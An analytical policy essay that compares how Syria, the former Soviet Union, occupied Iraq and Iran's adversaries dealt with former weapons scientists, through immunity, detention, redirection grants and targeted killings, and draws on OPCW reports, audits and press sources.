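Offering asylum could encourage informants to invent information, as the Americans learned from Rafid al-Janabi, an Iraqi chemical engineer they called Curveball. After seeking asylum in Germany in 1999, he told German intelligence that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories. He was safe abroad, but he also gained by having something to tell. The United States used his story in its case for war. The Iraq Survey Group could not find the laboratories, and in 2011 he admitted that he had made them up.

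### Syria's new government and the OPCW

Assad's government fell to rebel forces on 8 December 2024. Syria had joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and given up about 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents, but Assad kept part of the programme and went on using it. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which verifies compliance with the convention, had spent eleven years trying to find out what he had left off his declaration. *Fate of Syrian Chemical Weapons Uncertain After Assad's Fall* (Rozei, 2025) describes the OPCW's concern in the days after he fled that air strikes on military sites, which news media attributed to Israel, could destroy evidence and leave dangerous chemicals uncontrolled.

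Syria's new government invited the OPCW's director-general to Damascus in February 2025. It was willing to help, but its leaders had been Assad's enemies and had never seen his files. They told the OPCW that they did not know which parts of the chemical weapons programme he had failed to declare, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2025). The people who did know were former employees of the regime they had overthrown, unlike in Iraq in the 1990s, where the government itself knew the answers and withheld them.

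Finding those people took time. In October 2025 the OPCW gave the authorities a list of former programme staff and others it wanted to interview. By late November none of them had come forward through that request, although inspectors had already talked to some former experts. The only number is in SANA's *Syria pledges full cooperation with OPCW, seeks restoration of rights* (2025), which reports that Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, Mohamad Katoub, spoke that month of at least nine witnesses. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) reports that by May 2026 inspectors had held "multiple rounds" of interviews, visited more than 20 locations and taken 19 samples. Assad had declared 26 locations and the OPCW suspects more than 100 others, so inspectors had visited perhaps one in six of the total.

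Documents reached the OPCW faster than witnesses did. The Syrian authorities handed over 34 sealed boxes in January 2026 and three more in March. *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026) quotes Syria's UN ambassador as saying that the total had passed 60,000 pages by June. He also counted 32 OPCW visits, though not necessarily to 32 different sites. The OPCW warned in its April report that analysing the papers would take a great deal of time, as well as expertise that only people familiar with the Syrian file had. Former staff could shorten that work considerably by explaining what a code name or an invoice referred to.

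In May 2026 inspectors searching undeclared sites in central Syria and near the northern coast found aerial bombs and rockets that Assad had hidden, more than 70 according to Katoub. Al-bab's *Syria arrests 18 chemical weapons suspects as Russia mocks renewed investigation efforts* (2026) reports that the inspectors also found ingredients for the nerve agent sarin, equipment for mixing it, and hexamine, which Assad's forces had used as a stabiliser. Some of the bombs were the type Assad's air force dropped on Khan Shaykhun in 2017, and some of the rockets were the type that hit Ghouta, outside Damascus, in 2013.

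The OPCW has not explained what led it to the bombs, so the discovery should not be credited to the interviews. Syrian reconnaissance teams had visited two suspected sites by November 2025. In its May report, the OPCW cited interviews, samples and documents as its reason for thinking that Syria might have to declare at least four of the locations inspectors had visited, and it planned further work to settle the question.

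Syria amended its declaration in June. In July the OPCW's Executive Council restored the voting and other rights Syria had lost in 2021. In August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 of the bombs, which were empty. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told the Security Council on 3 September that this was the first time since 2014 that inspectors had confirmed the destruction of Syrian chemical munitions (transcript in United Nations' *The situation in the Middle East* (2026)).

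Factors other than the experts' willingness to talk limit this cooperation. The OPCW withdrew its staff on 17 March, during the war between Iran and the United States and Israel, and could not resume deployments until later in the spring. The Syrian army is investigating how 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared from a site near Aleppo that it had already reported to the inspectors. Katoub does not expect the declaration ever to be completely accurate.

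### Seeking testimony and prosecuting the same people

On the day the OPCW circulated its May report, Katoub announced that Syria had detained 18 people suspected of involvement in the chemical weapons programme. They included senior military, political and technical officials, according to *Remnants of Assad's chemical weapons program recovered, Syrian official says* (Deutsch, 2026). Several had been major generals, and at least four were on European, British or American sanctions lists. In July the police arrested a former colonel, Ahmad Habib Ali, who allegedly managed the sarin stockpile and supervised the production of about 20 chemical bombs (Ynet, *Syria arrests ex-Assad chemical weapons chief over 2013 and 2017 sarin attacks*, 2026). By September Syria was preparing its first court hearing on the use of chemical weapons.

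A man with Ali's alleged job would be an ideal witness for the OPCW, since he would know how many bombs there were and where they went, but he would also be an obvious defendant. The Jerusalem Post's *Syria arrests former officer on suspicion of overseeing sarin bomb production* lists murder and taking part in the use of prohibited weapons among the possible charges.

The OPCW's structure worsens the conflict between learning from scientists and prosecuting them. Until 2025 it had one team to check Syria's declaration and another to identify the people behind chemical attacks. Since June 2025 a single Office of Special Missions has handled both tasks, which saves effort because the same documents serve both purposes. The OPCW also has a mandate to pass information about attacks to a UN body that helps prosecutors. An engineer who agrees to explain a production line therefore cannot be sure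 that his answers will be used only to check Syria's declaration.

Abdulghany (2026), in *Syria on the Road to Trials of Chemical Weapons Use*, argues that Syrian prosecutors should bring chemical weapons charges only where they can identify a specific incident and the evidence for it. He is concerned with sound prosecutions, but his rule would also help inspectors. A chemist who had made sarin years ago, and whom nothing tied to a particular attack, would have less to fear from an interview. However, the rule would give the chemist a reason to be vague about which batch went into which bomb, which both inspectors and victims want to know.

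Another option is use immunity, which protects the testimony instead of the person. The witness has to answer, and prosecutors may not use the answers, or anything they lead to, against that witness. They can still bring a case on evidence obtained independently. This concedes much less than Ishii received, and it suits Syria rather well, because 60,000 pages of documents could support charges without anyone's confession. Prosecutors would have to record the evidence they already had before starting the interviews, or a defence lawyer could argue that every later document had come from the protected testimony.

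South Africa also questioned its weapons scientists after apartheid. Its Truth and Reconciliation Commission held hearings in 1998 on the old government's secret chemical and biological weapons programme, and several of the scientists described their work in public. Prosecutors separately charged the programme's head, Wouter Basson, and gave some witnesses who had taken part in the programme indemnity in return for honest evidence. The public learned a great deal about the programme, but the court acquitted Basson in 2002.

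Victims can fairly object that even limited immunity favours the people who made the attacks possible. Katoub has called accountability "a measure of nonrecurrence", and the convention requires member states to criminalize work on chemical weapons. A blanket amnesty would therefore be hard for Syria to defend, and probably unnecessary. The people who ordered and carried out the attacks are the strongest candidates for trial, while technicians and junior chemists are often better witnesses to what the programme made and where it kept it. The two groups overlap, as Ali's case suggests, but a written rule protecting technicians and junior chemists would still leave most of those who ordered and carried out the attacks open to prosecution.

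### Immunity, detention and cooperation compared

Immunity in Japan produced the most detailed technical information from the scientists themselves, but only after the Americans had independent evidence of the human experiments and the witnesses faced a worse alternative in the Soviet Union. When Sanders questioned Naito without either advantage, Naito denied the experiments. Detention in Iraq helped to confirm that the weapons were gone, though searching the country did more, and Jafar's account suggests that the scientists would have said much the same if they had been free. In Syria, documents and site visits have so far produced more visible results than interviews, and inspectors have yet to visit most of the suspected locations.

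Justice suffered most in Japan, where the bargain also required secrecy. That secrecy helped American officials dismiss the accounts of survivors and the Soviet court for more than thirty years. In Iraq, the scientists lost years of freedom without any court deciding what they had done. The Iraqi tribunal that tried the chemical attacks on the Kurds convicted commanders and officials. Frans van Anraat, a Dutch businessman who had sold Iraq the chemicals, was one of the few people imprisoned for supplying those weapons. A Dutch court sentenced him in 2005. Syria has not yet given up or completed any prosecutions. Nanar Hawach of the International Crisis Group points out in Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria* (2026) that accountability is advancing because it now serves Syria's interest in sanctions relief. That interest may weaken now that Syria has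 regained its rights in the OPCW.

None of these arrangements removed the expertise. Ishii's researchers went into medicine and business, and Japan did not revive its programme, though that owed more to the occupation and post-war politics than to the bargain. In Iraq, Duelfer's group expected most former weapons scientists to look for civilian work but remained concerned, because a single expert can sometimes make a difference. Insurgents tried to make chemical weapons in 2003 and 2004, but they relied on an inexperienced Baghdad chemist and failed, which suggests that they had not managed to recruit the former weapons scientists.

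Syria has detained some of the leading people from Assad's chemical weapons programme, but there is no public account of where most of the others are or how they earn a living. Randa Slim of the Stimson Center, a Washington research group, warns that former officials may still have access to materials or information they could sell to armed groups. Hadawe (2026) reports in *Syria discusses addressing ousted regime's chemical weapons legacy at OPCW event* that Syria's delegation to the event, on 24 November 2026, discussed rebuilding the country's technical capacity to find and destroy what Assad left behind. The government has a use for his former chemists and technicians in this work, since they are probably among those who best know where to look.

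## Paying weapons scientists to do civilian work: the former Soviet Union and Iraq

In the 1960s West Germany offered jobs to bring a handful of rocket engineers home from Egypt. Thirty years later, the United States and its allies tried the same approach with tens of thousands of scientists in the former Soviet Union, and called it redirection. The Soviet Union had collapsed in December 1991 without being conquered, and its successor states had their own governments, so the donors could not order its scientists to do anything. The case still matters for defeated states because governments tried redirection there on a large scale and researchers tried to measure whether it worked.

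The donors first identify people with dangerous skills, usually with help from the scientists' own government. They then fund civilian research at the institutes where these people already work, pay the scientists directly, and keep in contact through visits, reports and conferences.

### The International Science and Technology Center

State funding for Russian science fell by three-quarters between 1991 and 1994, according to the Wilson Center's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*. In November 1992 the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed to set up the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC) in Moscow. Russia's parliament, which was in open conflict with President Boris Yeltsin, refused to consider the agreement. According to *Science in the Pursuit of Peace* (Alessi and Lehman 1998), the founders sent staff to Moscow anyway, and they prepared projects in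 offices provided by the Russian atomic energy ministry while they waited. The centre opened in March 1994 under a provisional arrangement. A smaller sister centre in Kyiv began funding projects in 1995.

The centres were mainly for senior scientists who had worked on nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or on missiles. Nobody had a list of them. GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2001) reports that the centres estimated there were between 30,000 and 75,000 when the Soviet Union fell. A team applied through its institute, and its government had to approve the project and certify that the scientists had weapons expertise. The American government could not check the scientists' expertise for itself.

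American reviewers then looked at the science and at whether the work could help anyone build a weapon. They turned down a proposal for a rocket to launch several satellites at once, because the same technology could launch several warheads. The United States normally funded a project by itself only if at least half the team were senior weapons scientists. In early 2001 it reviewed 148 proposals for the Moscow centre, found that 92 met its criteria, and had money for 31.

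The centres paid wages tax-free into the scientists' personal bank accounts. A senior scientist got $20 to $22 a day, when the average wage was about $4 a day in Russia and $2 in Ukraine. Their institutes received no more than 10 per cent of a project's cost for heat, electricity and other overheads. Centre staff visited each project at least once and interviewed scientists in confidence about their timesheets and experiments. UN inspectors in Iraq, who were asking about hidden weapons, had found confidential interviews hard to arrange.

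By March 2001 the two centres had received $328.5 million for projects, almost half of it from the United States and about a third from the European Union. ISTC's *Fact Sheets* (2018) gives the first centre's total by the end of 2017 as more than $1.2 billion in projects and over 76,000 scientists. ISTC's *Fact Sheet*, an undated summary, gives higher figures of more than $1.6 billion and 80,000. Of the $1.2 billion, $569.4 million went to scientists as grants, or about $7,500 per person over 24 years.

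Most of the work was part-time. In 2000, three quarters of the senior scientists on American-funded projects worked on them for 100 days or less. A Russian scientist who worked 100 days at $20 a day earned about twice the average worker's annual pay, so a part-time grant could relieve the money worries that had alarmed Western governments. But the agreements did not stop scientists from doing weapons research for their institutes between projects, and auditors had no right to see records of that work.

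### What Russian scientists said they would do

For the programme's first decade, there was little evidence that it changed anyone's behaviour. Deborah Yarsike Ball, an analyst at the Livermore weapons laboratory, and the sociologist Theodore Gerber criticised this lack of evidence in *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue*, a PONARS Eurasia policy memo about their own attempt to find some.

For *Russian Scientists and Rogue States*, Ball and Gerber (2005) surveyed more than 600 physicists, chemists and biologists at 20 Russian institutes. Half had received a Western grant, 12 per cent had applied without success, and 38 per cent had never applied. The main question, as the State Department describes it, was whether they would consider taking a job of at least a year in Iran, Iraq, North Korea or Syria. Ball and Gerber report that about a fifth said they would.

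Among those who had received a Western grant, 12 per cent would consider it, compared with 25 per cent of the others. (Each group made up half the sample, so the overall share should be about 18 or 19 per cent. Ball gave 21 per cent in a lecture, so the group figures may include some statistical adjustment.) Older scientists, women and people living in or near Moscow were less willing to go. Experience of weapons research made no difference.

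Ball concluded that "the programs work". The survey supports her, but less firmly than her wording suggests. The State Department paid for the survey to evaluate its own programme. The Ministry of Atomic Energy kept the researchers out of its institutes, so the survey missed the core of the nuclear weapons complex, where a single defection might matter most. Scientists who win Western grants may also differ from the rest in ways that could make a job in North Korea less attractive even without the grant. For example, they may be more talented or have more friends in the West.

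Another survey result partly answers this last objection. Scientists with Western grants were also less willing to go than those with only Russian grants. Winners of Russian grants presumably had talent too, so talent alone probably does not explain the difference, though Western contacts still might. Comparing Western grant winners with rejected applicants would help more, because both groups had wanted Western money, but there were only about 70 rejected applicants.

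A survey of intentions also cannot show how many people would actually leave, because it is much easier to say you would consider a job in North Korea than to uproot your family and take it. In *Swords into Market Shares*, Glenn Schweitzer (2000) found that few Russian weapons specialists had sold their secrets, even though tens of thousands had left their laboratories to become traders and handymen. He had been the centre's first director, so he had no obvious reason to play down the danger. His finding suggests that many who told the survey they would consider going were never likely to go. The grants may have stopped a few defections, perhaps important ones, but nobody can work out how many from a 13-percentage-point gap in stated willingness.

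The survey question about working abroad also missed experts who could help a foreign programme without leaving Russia, for example by teaching foreign students. Parrish and Robinson (2000) warned that the danger increasingly came from training foreigners at institutes in the former Soviet Union. In July 1998 the Russian government closed a course for Iranian students at a technical university in St Petersburg on national security grounds.

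### Whether the money reached the right people

The most damaging criticism concerned a sister programme, the US Energy Department's Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention. It also paid former Soviet weapons scientists, often through the two centres' accounts, but it worked with American companies to turn their research into products. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007) examined the payment records of 97 of its projects. Of the 6,453 people paid on those projects, 54 per cent claimed no experience with weapons of mass destruction, and 972 had been born in 1970 or later, making them too young to have done much for Soviet weapons.

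Auditors interviewed officials at 22 institutes, and those at 10 said the money helped them recruit and keep younger staff. Bellona (2008) reports that John Dingell, who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, asked whether the programme had "perversely funded" a new generation of Russian weapons scientists.

The auditors also doubted the department's claim to have helped create 2,790 private-sector jobs. One institute reported 350 jobs but could account for only 160, most of them part-time. An official at an American company calculated his job figure by dividing what the company spent at the institutes by the average salary of an engineer in Moscow.

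The programme's defenders had reasonable answers to some of this. Alessi and Lehman, who helped to govern the Moscow centre, had argued years earlier that weapons scientists moving into civilian research needed colleagues who knew the new field. Some participants may also have kept quiet about their past, and three officials at American laboratories said Russian law forbade them to ask about it. Livermore officials defended paying younger people by arguing that weapons expertise passes from one generation to the next.

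The Livermore argument is the weakest of these. If expertise passes to the young, then helping a weapons institute hire graduates gives the veterans someone to teach. MacKenzie and Spinardi's work on tacit knowledge suggests that such teaching is how a weapons programme keeps its expertise.

The donors mainly wanted to keep Russia's weapons expertise from other countries. If they also wanted it to fade, the grants were counterproductive. But Russia was going to keep its nuclear weapons in any case, and an institute that could pay its staff was less likely to lose them to Iran. On that view, supporting the institutes was an acceptable side effect. This argument fails for biological weapons, which Russia had promised not to have. The programme also reached only scientists whom the government was willing to let foreigners meet, and four biological institutes under the Russian defence ministry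 never submitted a proposal.

Payments to people who no longer needed them were harder to defend. The State Department had begun to "graduate" institutes that could pay salaries regularly and attract other money, but in 2007 the Energy Department was funding 35 projects at 17 institutes that had graduated from the State Department's programme.

### Russia leaves

By then Russian officials were saying openly that they did not need the help, as the deputy head of the atomic energy agency did in 2006. Staff at 14 of the 22 institutes told the auditors that salaries arrived on time and that there was little risk of anyone leaving for a hostile state. The Russian economy had grown by about 6 per cent a year since 1998, which had probably helped the scientists more than the grants had.

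Russia announced in 2010 that it would withdraw from the ISTC. The centre moved from Moscow to Astana, Kazakhstan, in July 2015, and its members signed a new agreement without Russia that December. The centre could no longer run projects in Russia, which had the most former Soviet weapons scientists. The ISTC says it paid about $3.5 million in grants to 1,129 people in 2016, whereas American-funded projects alone had employed about 6,500 senior scientists in 2000.

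The new agreement also widened the centre's task to countering the spread of dangerous knowledge and materials anywhere in the world, and any country may now join. The centre still funds civilian research in the Caucasus and Central Asia, and it also runs training and workshops on subjects such as laboratory safety, nuclear security and export controls, some of them in the Middle East and Africa. Most of this work concerns handling dangerous science safely, which is useful but quite far from the original problem of unpaid bomb designers.

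By the time Russia left, poverty was no longer the main worry, but the West lost regular contact with the institutes. Western scientists had been visiting once-secret laboratories and getting to know the people who worked there, and this was just as valuable after Russia grew richer.

### The programme for Iraqi scientists

The United States could draw on the Soviet experience when it occupied Iraq in 2003, but it began by putting many of Iraq's weapons experts out of work. Most of them were civil servants, and the largest group worked for the Military Industrialization Commission, a network of dozens of state companies. The American-led occupation authority broke up this network and moved roughly 50,000 of its employees to the finance ministry, where they had nothing to do and received little pay. Most of the experts were among them, though only a small minority of the 50,000 knew anything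 about banned weapons.

Another order banned senior members of the Baath Party, Saddam Hussein's ruling party, from all government jobs. The ban covered many of the leading weapons scientists, because Saddam's government had given them high rank. It was meant to remove the old regime from power, but it also barred these chemists and engineers from working for the state, the employer most likely to want them.

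In December 2003 the State Department's *Redirection of Iraqi Weapons of Mass Destruction (WMD) Experts* (2003) announced a two-year programme to keep Iraqi weapons scientists from helping "countries of concern" and to employ them in rebuilding Iraq. It began with $2 million, and The Washington Times (2003) reported that up to $20 million would follow. The department thought "hundreds" of Iraqis might qualify. Jaffe's *US sponsors Iraqi scientists* reports that Jonathan Tucker, a specialist in biological weapons, said Iraq had trained more than a thousand people with doctorates in weapons work.

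Smallwood and Liimatainen's *Securing WMD Expertise* (2011) is the best account of what happened next. Peter Smallwood, a biologist, ran the programme in Baghdad from August 2004, so he had a motive to blame its failures on a lack of support. But he is frank about how little it achieved.

The programme opened an office outside the fortified Green Zone, and about a dozen senior Iraqi scientists helped to choose and vet its members. By June 2004 it had recruited about 40 weapons experts, and over the next year or so membership passed 120. Members received a stipend, took workshops on using the internet and writing proposals, and drew up civilian projects, some of them large, such as restarting pesticide factories or building water treatment plants.

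None of the large projects went ahead, because neither the $20 million from Washington nor the $37.5 million the programme expected from Iraqi oil revenues arrived. Other budgets were announced but mostly never funded. *Iraq's WMD Scientists in the Crossfire* (Hunter and Salama, 2006) cites occupation plans to spend more than $100 million on keeping and redirecting weapons experts by 2006. Smallwood and Liimatainen think these announcements did harm, because officials in Washington assumed somebody else was already paying and did not ask Congress for more.

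In January 2005 the State Department said that the programme had employed some 120 Iraqi scientists outside weapons work (United Press International, *120 Iraqi scientists no more make weapons*, 2005). But according to Smallwood, Iraqi ministries hired about two dozen of the programme's members and universities took a few more, while most had no job and lived on the stipend. The department had probably counted everyone who received a stipend as employed.

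The US Energy Department had run 29 projects of its own by May 2007, at a cost of about $2.7 million. They covered subjects such as radon exposure and salt-tolerant wheat, and most had no commercial prospects. The State Department's effort continued at a low level until 2009, six years after the invasion, when a successor programme began to offer more research grants and fellowships.

### How many scientists died or left

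Nobody has a reliable count of the Iraqi weapons experts who were killed or who emigrated. The figures people quote are for academics in general. In September 2005 Iraq's higher education ministry said that assassins had killed 146 university professors in two years. An engineering professor in Baghdad counted at least 58 professors, 150 doctors and dozens of scientists from ministries and institutes over roughly the same period. Some of the dead had taught Arabic or history, so weapons work was not the only reason for the killings, and perhaps not a common one.

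There is better evidence of attacks on people who cooperated with the Americans. Besides the killing he described to Congress, David Kay said that another scientist had survived being shot six times. Smallwood and Liimatainen report that insurgents threatened some experts who worked with the Americans and killed others, but do not say how many.

Emigration is just as poorly documented. Other senior experts left besides Jafar, the former head of the nuclear programme. The Christian Science Monitor's *A $20 million carrot to keep WMD scientists in Iraq* reported in December 2003 that important scientists had already left for Syria, Sudan and other countries, and that the head of Saddam's long-range missile programme had reportedly fled to Iran. If he did, he left before the redirection programme had an office.

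Experts disagreed about how much these departures mattered. John Bolton, then a senior State Department official, told Congress in June 2003 that the scientists were the biggest threat remaining from Iraq's weapons programmes. Kay and Scott Ritter, another former inspector, thought that Iraqi know-how was too backward to interest Iraq's neighbours. Smallwood and Liimatainen accept that it was out of date but argue that it could still help a beginner, especially an armed group. In 2006 the leader of al-Qaeda in Iraq publicly asked the country's weapons scientists to join him, saying "We are in dire need of you." The risk was probably low for nuclear weapons, which need a large industry, and higher for simple chemical ones.

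### Why occupation made redirection harder

American auditors worried about how heavily the programme in the former Soviet Union depended on the scientists' own governments. These governments chose who could apply, vouched for applicants' backgrounds and could keep foreigners out of whole institutes. But they also provided buildings, directors and a chain of command. These were still in place and needed only funding, so the Moscow centre could add grants to existing jobs.

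In Iraq, the occupiers had dismantled the weapons scientists' employer, and looters had destroyed the laboratories, including the doors and electrical wiring. The banks barely functioned, so moving the stipends into the country was slow. Nobody had a good list of the experts. Before the war, Iraq had given UN inspectors a list of about 500 names, but it was incomplete and included people who knew nothing about weapons.

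A single American ran the programme in Baghdad for most of its first year, and nobody ran it for two months in 2004. The Americans had also detained some of the scientists' colleagues, so a chemist who received an invitation had to wonder whether it would lead to funding or detention. Direct payment and regular contact had been strengths of the programme in the former Soviet Union, but in Baghdad they could reveal to insurgents that a scientist took American money, and many members preferred to take the stipend, stay at home and attract as little attention as possible.

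Some of these problems were avoidable. The occupation authority could have kept the experts on the payroll while it decided what to do with them, just as Libya kept paying its scientists when it gave up its weapons programmes. An exemption from the Baath Party ban, limited to weapons experts and to civilian posts, would have had few drawbacks, though Iraqis who had suffered under the party might have resented it. Funding would also have helped more in 2004 than in 2009.

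Violence would have remained a problem even with better planning. David Albright, a former weapons inspector, argued in 2004 that the United States should help the scientists leave Iraq instead of trying to keep them there. This would have made them safer and kept them away from the insurgents, but it would also have deprived Iraq of engineers it badly needed to repair its power stations and water supply.

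## Killing scientists: what the attacks on Iran show about lost expertise

The attacks on Iran are the largest recent test of whether killing scientists removes knowledge, although Iran is not a defeated state under occupation. The American and Israeli strikes that began on 28 February 2026 killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, but his son succeeded him and the government quickly replaced other dead leaders, according to AFP's *The Iranian leaders killed in Israeli-US war* (2026). Washington and Tehran agreed in June to stop fighting, but American forces later resumed bombing and by 20 July had struck the country nine nights in a row, according to Naharnet's *US strikes hit civilian nuclear plant, kill one in northwest Iran* (2026). Neither attacker controls Iran, so neither can hire, detain or openly question its weapons scientists.

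### The scientists Israel killed in June 2025

Iran had long accused Israel of killing its scientists one at a time, which Israel had not admitted. On the night of 12–13 June 2025, Israel killed nine at once and announced it the next day. Israel's armed forces (IDF, 2025) called them "significant knowledge centers". Al Majalla's *Can Israel kill Iran's nuclear know-how?* reports that Israeli intelligence had picked ten scientists by November 2024 and tracked their addresses and routines. Earlier attackers had struck scientists on their way to work, so the ten apparently thought they were safe at home. Israel hit the houses simultaneously so that nobody could warn the others, and killed the tenth man hours later.

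Israel's ambassador to France, Joshua Zarka, said at least 14 scientists were killed. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Significance of the Targeted Nuclear Scientists in the 12-Day War* lists 19 people, 11 named by Israel and eight by Iranian media. The Institute, a Washington research group, found no evidence that any of the eight had worked on nuclear weapons. One was the wife of a target, and another was an artificial intelligence researcher who died when a building opposite his home exploded. A third, Ali Bekai Karimi, may be the same man as Ali Bakouei Ketrimi on the Israeli list, since their names are so similar. The 19 are therefore reported deaths, and probably fewer of them were weapons experts.

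Nine of the 11 had worked in the Amad Plan, which Western governments and the IAEA regard as Iran's nuclear weapons project until 2003. All had ties to SPND, the defence ministry organisation that followed it, six as senior managers. Six were experts in explosives, four in test diagnostics and four in neutron initiators, the devices that start a bomb's chain reaction. Their average age was 60. Much of this information comes from unnamed Western officials and an archive that Israel stole from Tehran in 2018. Iran says its nuclear programme has always been peaceful.

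### The killings of 2026

There is no reliable total for the second war. Salem and Shalev, in *Before winding down the war*, describe several victims, a more mixed group than those of 2025.

| Name | Killed | Known role |
|---|---|---|
| Fereydoun Abbasi-Davani | 2025 | Led work on the neutron initiator; headed Iran's atomic energy organisation from 2011 to 2013 |
| Mohammad Mehdi Tehranchi | 2025 | Ran diagnostics for explosive tests under Amad; later president of Islamic Azad University |
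| Mohammad Reza Seddighi Saber | 2025 | Headed an SPND group working on explosives |
| Hossein Jabal Amelian | 2026 | Chairman of SPND |
| Ali Fouladvand | 2026 | In charge of research at SPND |
| Mohammad Reza Kia | 2026 | Doctoral student in nuclear engineering until 2017; no public record of weapons work |

It is uncertain which post Jabal Amelian held. Iran International (2026) published an Israeli list that identifies him as deputy defence minister and Reza Mozaffarinia, who was also killed, as head of SPND. Iran's state-run Press TV also reported the death of Mahsa Taheri, a 32-year-old missile scientist, in *32-year-old Iranian scientist who was identified by DNA 10 days after martyrdom* (2026).

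An Israeli security source told Salem and Shalev that the targets included libraries, archives, laboratories and "the ranks that could replace them". In 2025 Israel had mostly killed veterans whose experience was hard to replace, but in 2026 it also targeted their possible replacements.

### How much skill Iran lost

The Institute argues that Iran lost its most capable weapons staff and managers, and that secrecy made the loss worse. Secret programmes limit what each person knows to prevent leaks, so perhaps only a few people knew how the weapon's parts were meant to fit together. David Albright, who runs the Institute, said in a Reuters report carried by the Miami Herald (2026) that "knowledge can't be bombed, but know-how certainly can be destroyed". Israel also destroyed a copy of the nuclear archive in a Tehran basement.

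According to Vilches Arguello (2026), in *US, Israel Cripple Iran’s Nuclear Weaponization Work, New Report Shows*, the Institute cites estimates that before June 2025 Iran could probably have built a weapon in less than six months. By May 2026, the Institute thought Iran had a low chance of success even over one to two years, because the strikes had destroyed equipment and sites as well as killing people.

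Other specialists expect Iran to recover. Mark Fitzpatrick, a former American diplomat, told the Associated Press that Iran has substitutes "in maybe the next league down" who will get the job done eventually. Agahi argues that killing individual scientists doesn't destroy the scientific system that trained them or the knowledge they passed on. Ten of the 11 men on the Israeli list held university posts, so they had taught others a good deal.

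The programme's managers had also prepared for losing people. In meetings in 2003, as the Amad Plan was closing, Tehranchi called for documenting all the work, and a colleague, Masoud Alimohammadi, said they "should not lose quality staff". Alimohammadi died in an attack in 2010. Israel took 110,000 documents in 2018 and bombed the copy in the basement in 2025, but other copies may exist.

The two assessments differ less than they seem to. Fitzpatrick accepts that the killings cause delay, and the Institute says they make the task harder and failure more likely, but not that they make it impossible. Only Zarka went further, saying the killings made a weapon "almost" impossible. Fitzpatrick and the Institute disagree mainly about how much the students and deputies can do. Writing a thesis on neutron transport under Abbasi-Davani does not give someone experience in testing an initiator, and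 the full-scale project ended more than 20 years ago. But some of the work continued in secret after 2003, and nobody outside Iran knows how many younger people took part.

MacKenzie and Spinardi thought that uninventing the bomb would take a long break in weapons work. Al Majalla compares Israel's campaign with that standard and concludes, rightly it seems, that the campaign has set Iran's weapons work back by years but has not caused such a break.

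How much the killings set Iran back also depends on the kind of bomb. Nicole Grajewski, a specialist at Sciences Po in Paris, told Salem and Shalev that Iran's uranium and knowledge would be enough for a simple gun-type bomb, and that a rapid effort could take one to two years. Such a bomb fires one piece of uranium into another. It needs much more uranium than an implosion bomb, in which explosives squeeze the core, and is harder to fit on a missile. Most of the dead scientists' specialities applied to implosion bombs, so their deaths would set back a missile warhead more than a crude device.

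No published estimate isolates the effect of the killings. *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program* (Davenport, 2025) reports that after the first war, American military intelligence estimated a delay of a few months, the Pentagon one to two years, and Israel's atomic energy commission many years. These estimates covered the whole attack, including the bombing of enrichment plants. Zarka attributed a delay of "quite a number of years" to the deaths alone, but he gave no calculation and had a policy to defend.

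The best evidence on recovery comes from Israel. On 3 March 2026 its armed forces announced strikes on an underground complex, Min Zadai, where they said nuclear scientists were developing key components. The Jerusalem Post reports that the Institute suspects the site was central to attempts to recover weapons capabilities after June 2025. If so, surviving scientists were back at work within nine months of the first killings, which would be hard to reconcile with Zarka's claim. But it would not show that they were doing the work well, and Israel had an interest in describing the site this way.

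In later assessments, the programme is still described as delayed. Albright said in June 2026 that only "remnants" of it were left, according to Iran International, but he was talking mainly about centrifuges and buildings. In Ynet's *There's no single component* (2026), Avner Vilan, a former senior Israeli security official, says that Iran still has the expertise to continue. In November 2026, the Israeli nuclear specialist Ephraim Asculai told Cohen (*The threat from Isfahan*, 2026) that the strikes had significantly delayed the programme but that Iran kept the resources to rebuild.

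Iran maintains that the killings changed nothing important. One official said that hundreds of scientists could replace the dead, and Press TV's *Iran’s nuclear industry will survive war and strikes* (2026) argues that force cannot erase knowledge held by institutions. The president of Shahid Beheshti University, which lost five scientists, said that others could fill the gap but that it would take time. His remark deserves more weight than the official's because he admitted a loss.

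### Frightening off successors

Killing 14 people, or even 100, cannot remove the skills of a workforce that may number thousands, but it could still stop a programme if everyone else refused to join. During the June war, Israel used social media to threaten a much larger group of scientists with death if they worked on nuclear weapons, and offered rewards to informants. The United States later offered up to $20 million for information on the nuclear programme. Zarka expected that anyone asked to join a future weapons project would "think twice about it".

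To protect its surviving scientists, Iran moved them and their families to guarded villas in Tehran and on the northern coast, and replaced those who taught at universities. The move may itself have slowed the spread of skills, since experienced scientists in hiding have fewer students. It may also have made quitting harder for frightened scientists.

Such a threat works best if people who stay out of weapons work are safe. Kia's death and the talk of striking possible replacements make their safety less certain. Pavel Podvig, who studies Russia's arsenal, asked whether Israel would end up killing physics students. A young physicist who thinks a degree is enough to get him killed gains little by refusing a weapons job, which would at least provide him with guards.

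The Iranian state also honours the dead as martyrs, as Press TV's *National Elites Day* (2026) did that October. There are no public recruitment figures to show whether fear or anger has been stronger.

Deterring scientists also achieves less if their leaders want the bomb more. Sima Shine, a former head of research at Mossad, said in July 2026 that the dominant voices in Iran now called nuclear weapons a necessity. The bombing and the killing of Khamenei could explain that shift even if no scientist had died. Another danger is that Iranian scientists might sell their expertise to other states or armed groups, as Kelsey Davenport of the Arms Control Association warned in a report quoted by WWBL.

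### What nearly 100 cases can show

Georgia Tech's *Nuclear Scientists Have Long Been Targets in Covert Ops*, by Jenna Jordan and Rachel Whitlark, compares Iran with the nearly 100 cases of "targeting" nuclear scientists since 1944 in their dataset. They count captures, threats and injuries as targeting, as well as killings. In an earlier talk at the Notre Dame International Security Center, Whitlark counted 48 killings.

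At least four countries (the United States, Israel, Britain and the Soviet Union) targeted scientists working on nine national nuclear programmes. Since 1950 most of the targets have worked for Egypt, Iraq or Iran. Some were foreigners. In 1980 Mossad allegedly bombed the home and firm of Mario Fiorelli, an Italian engineer, to warn Europeans against helping Iraq.

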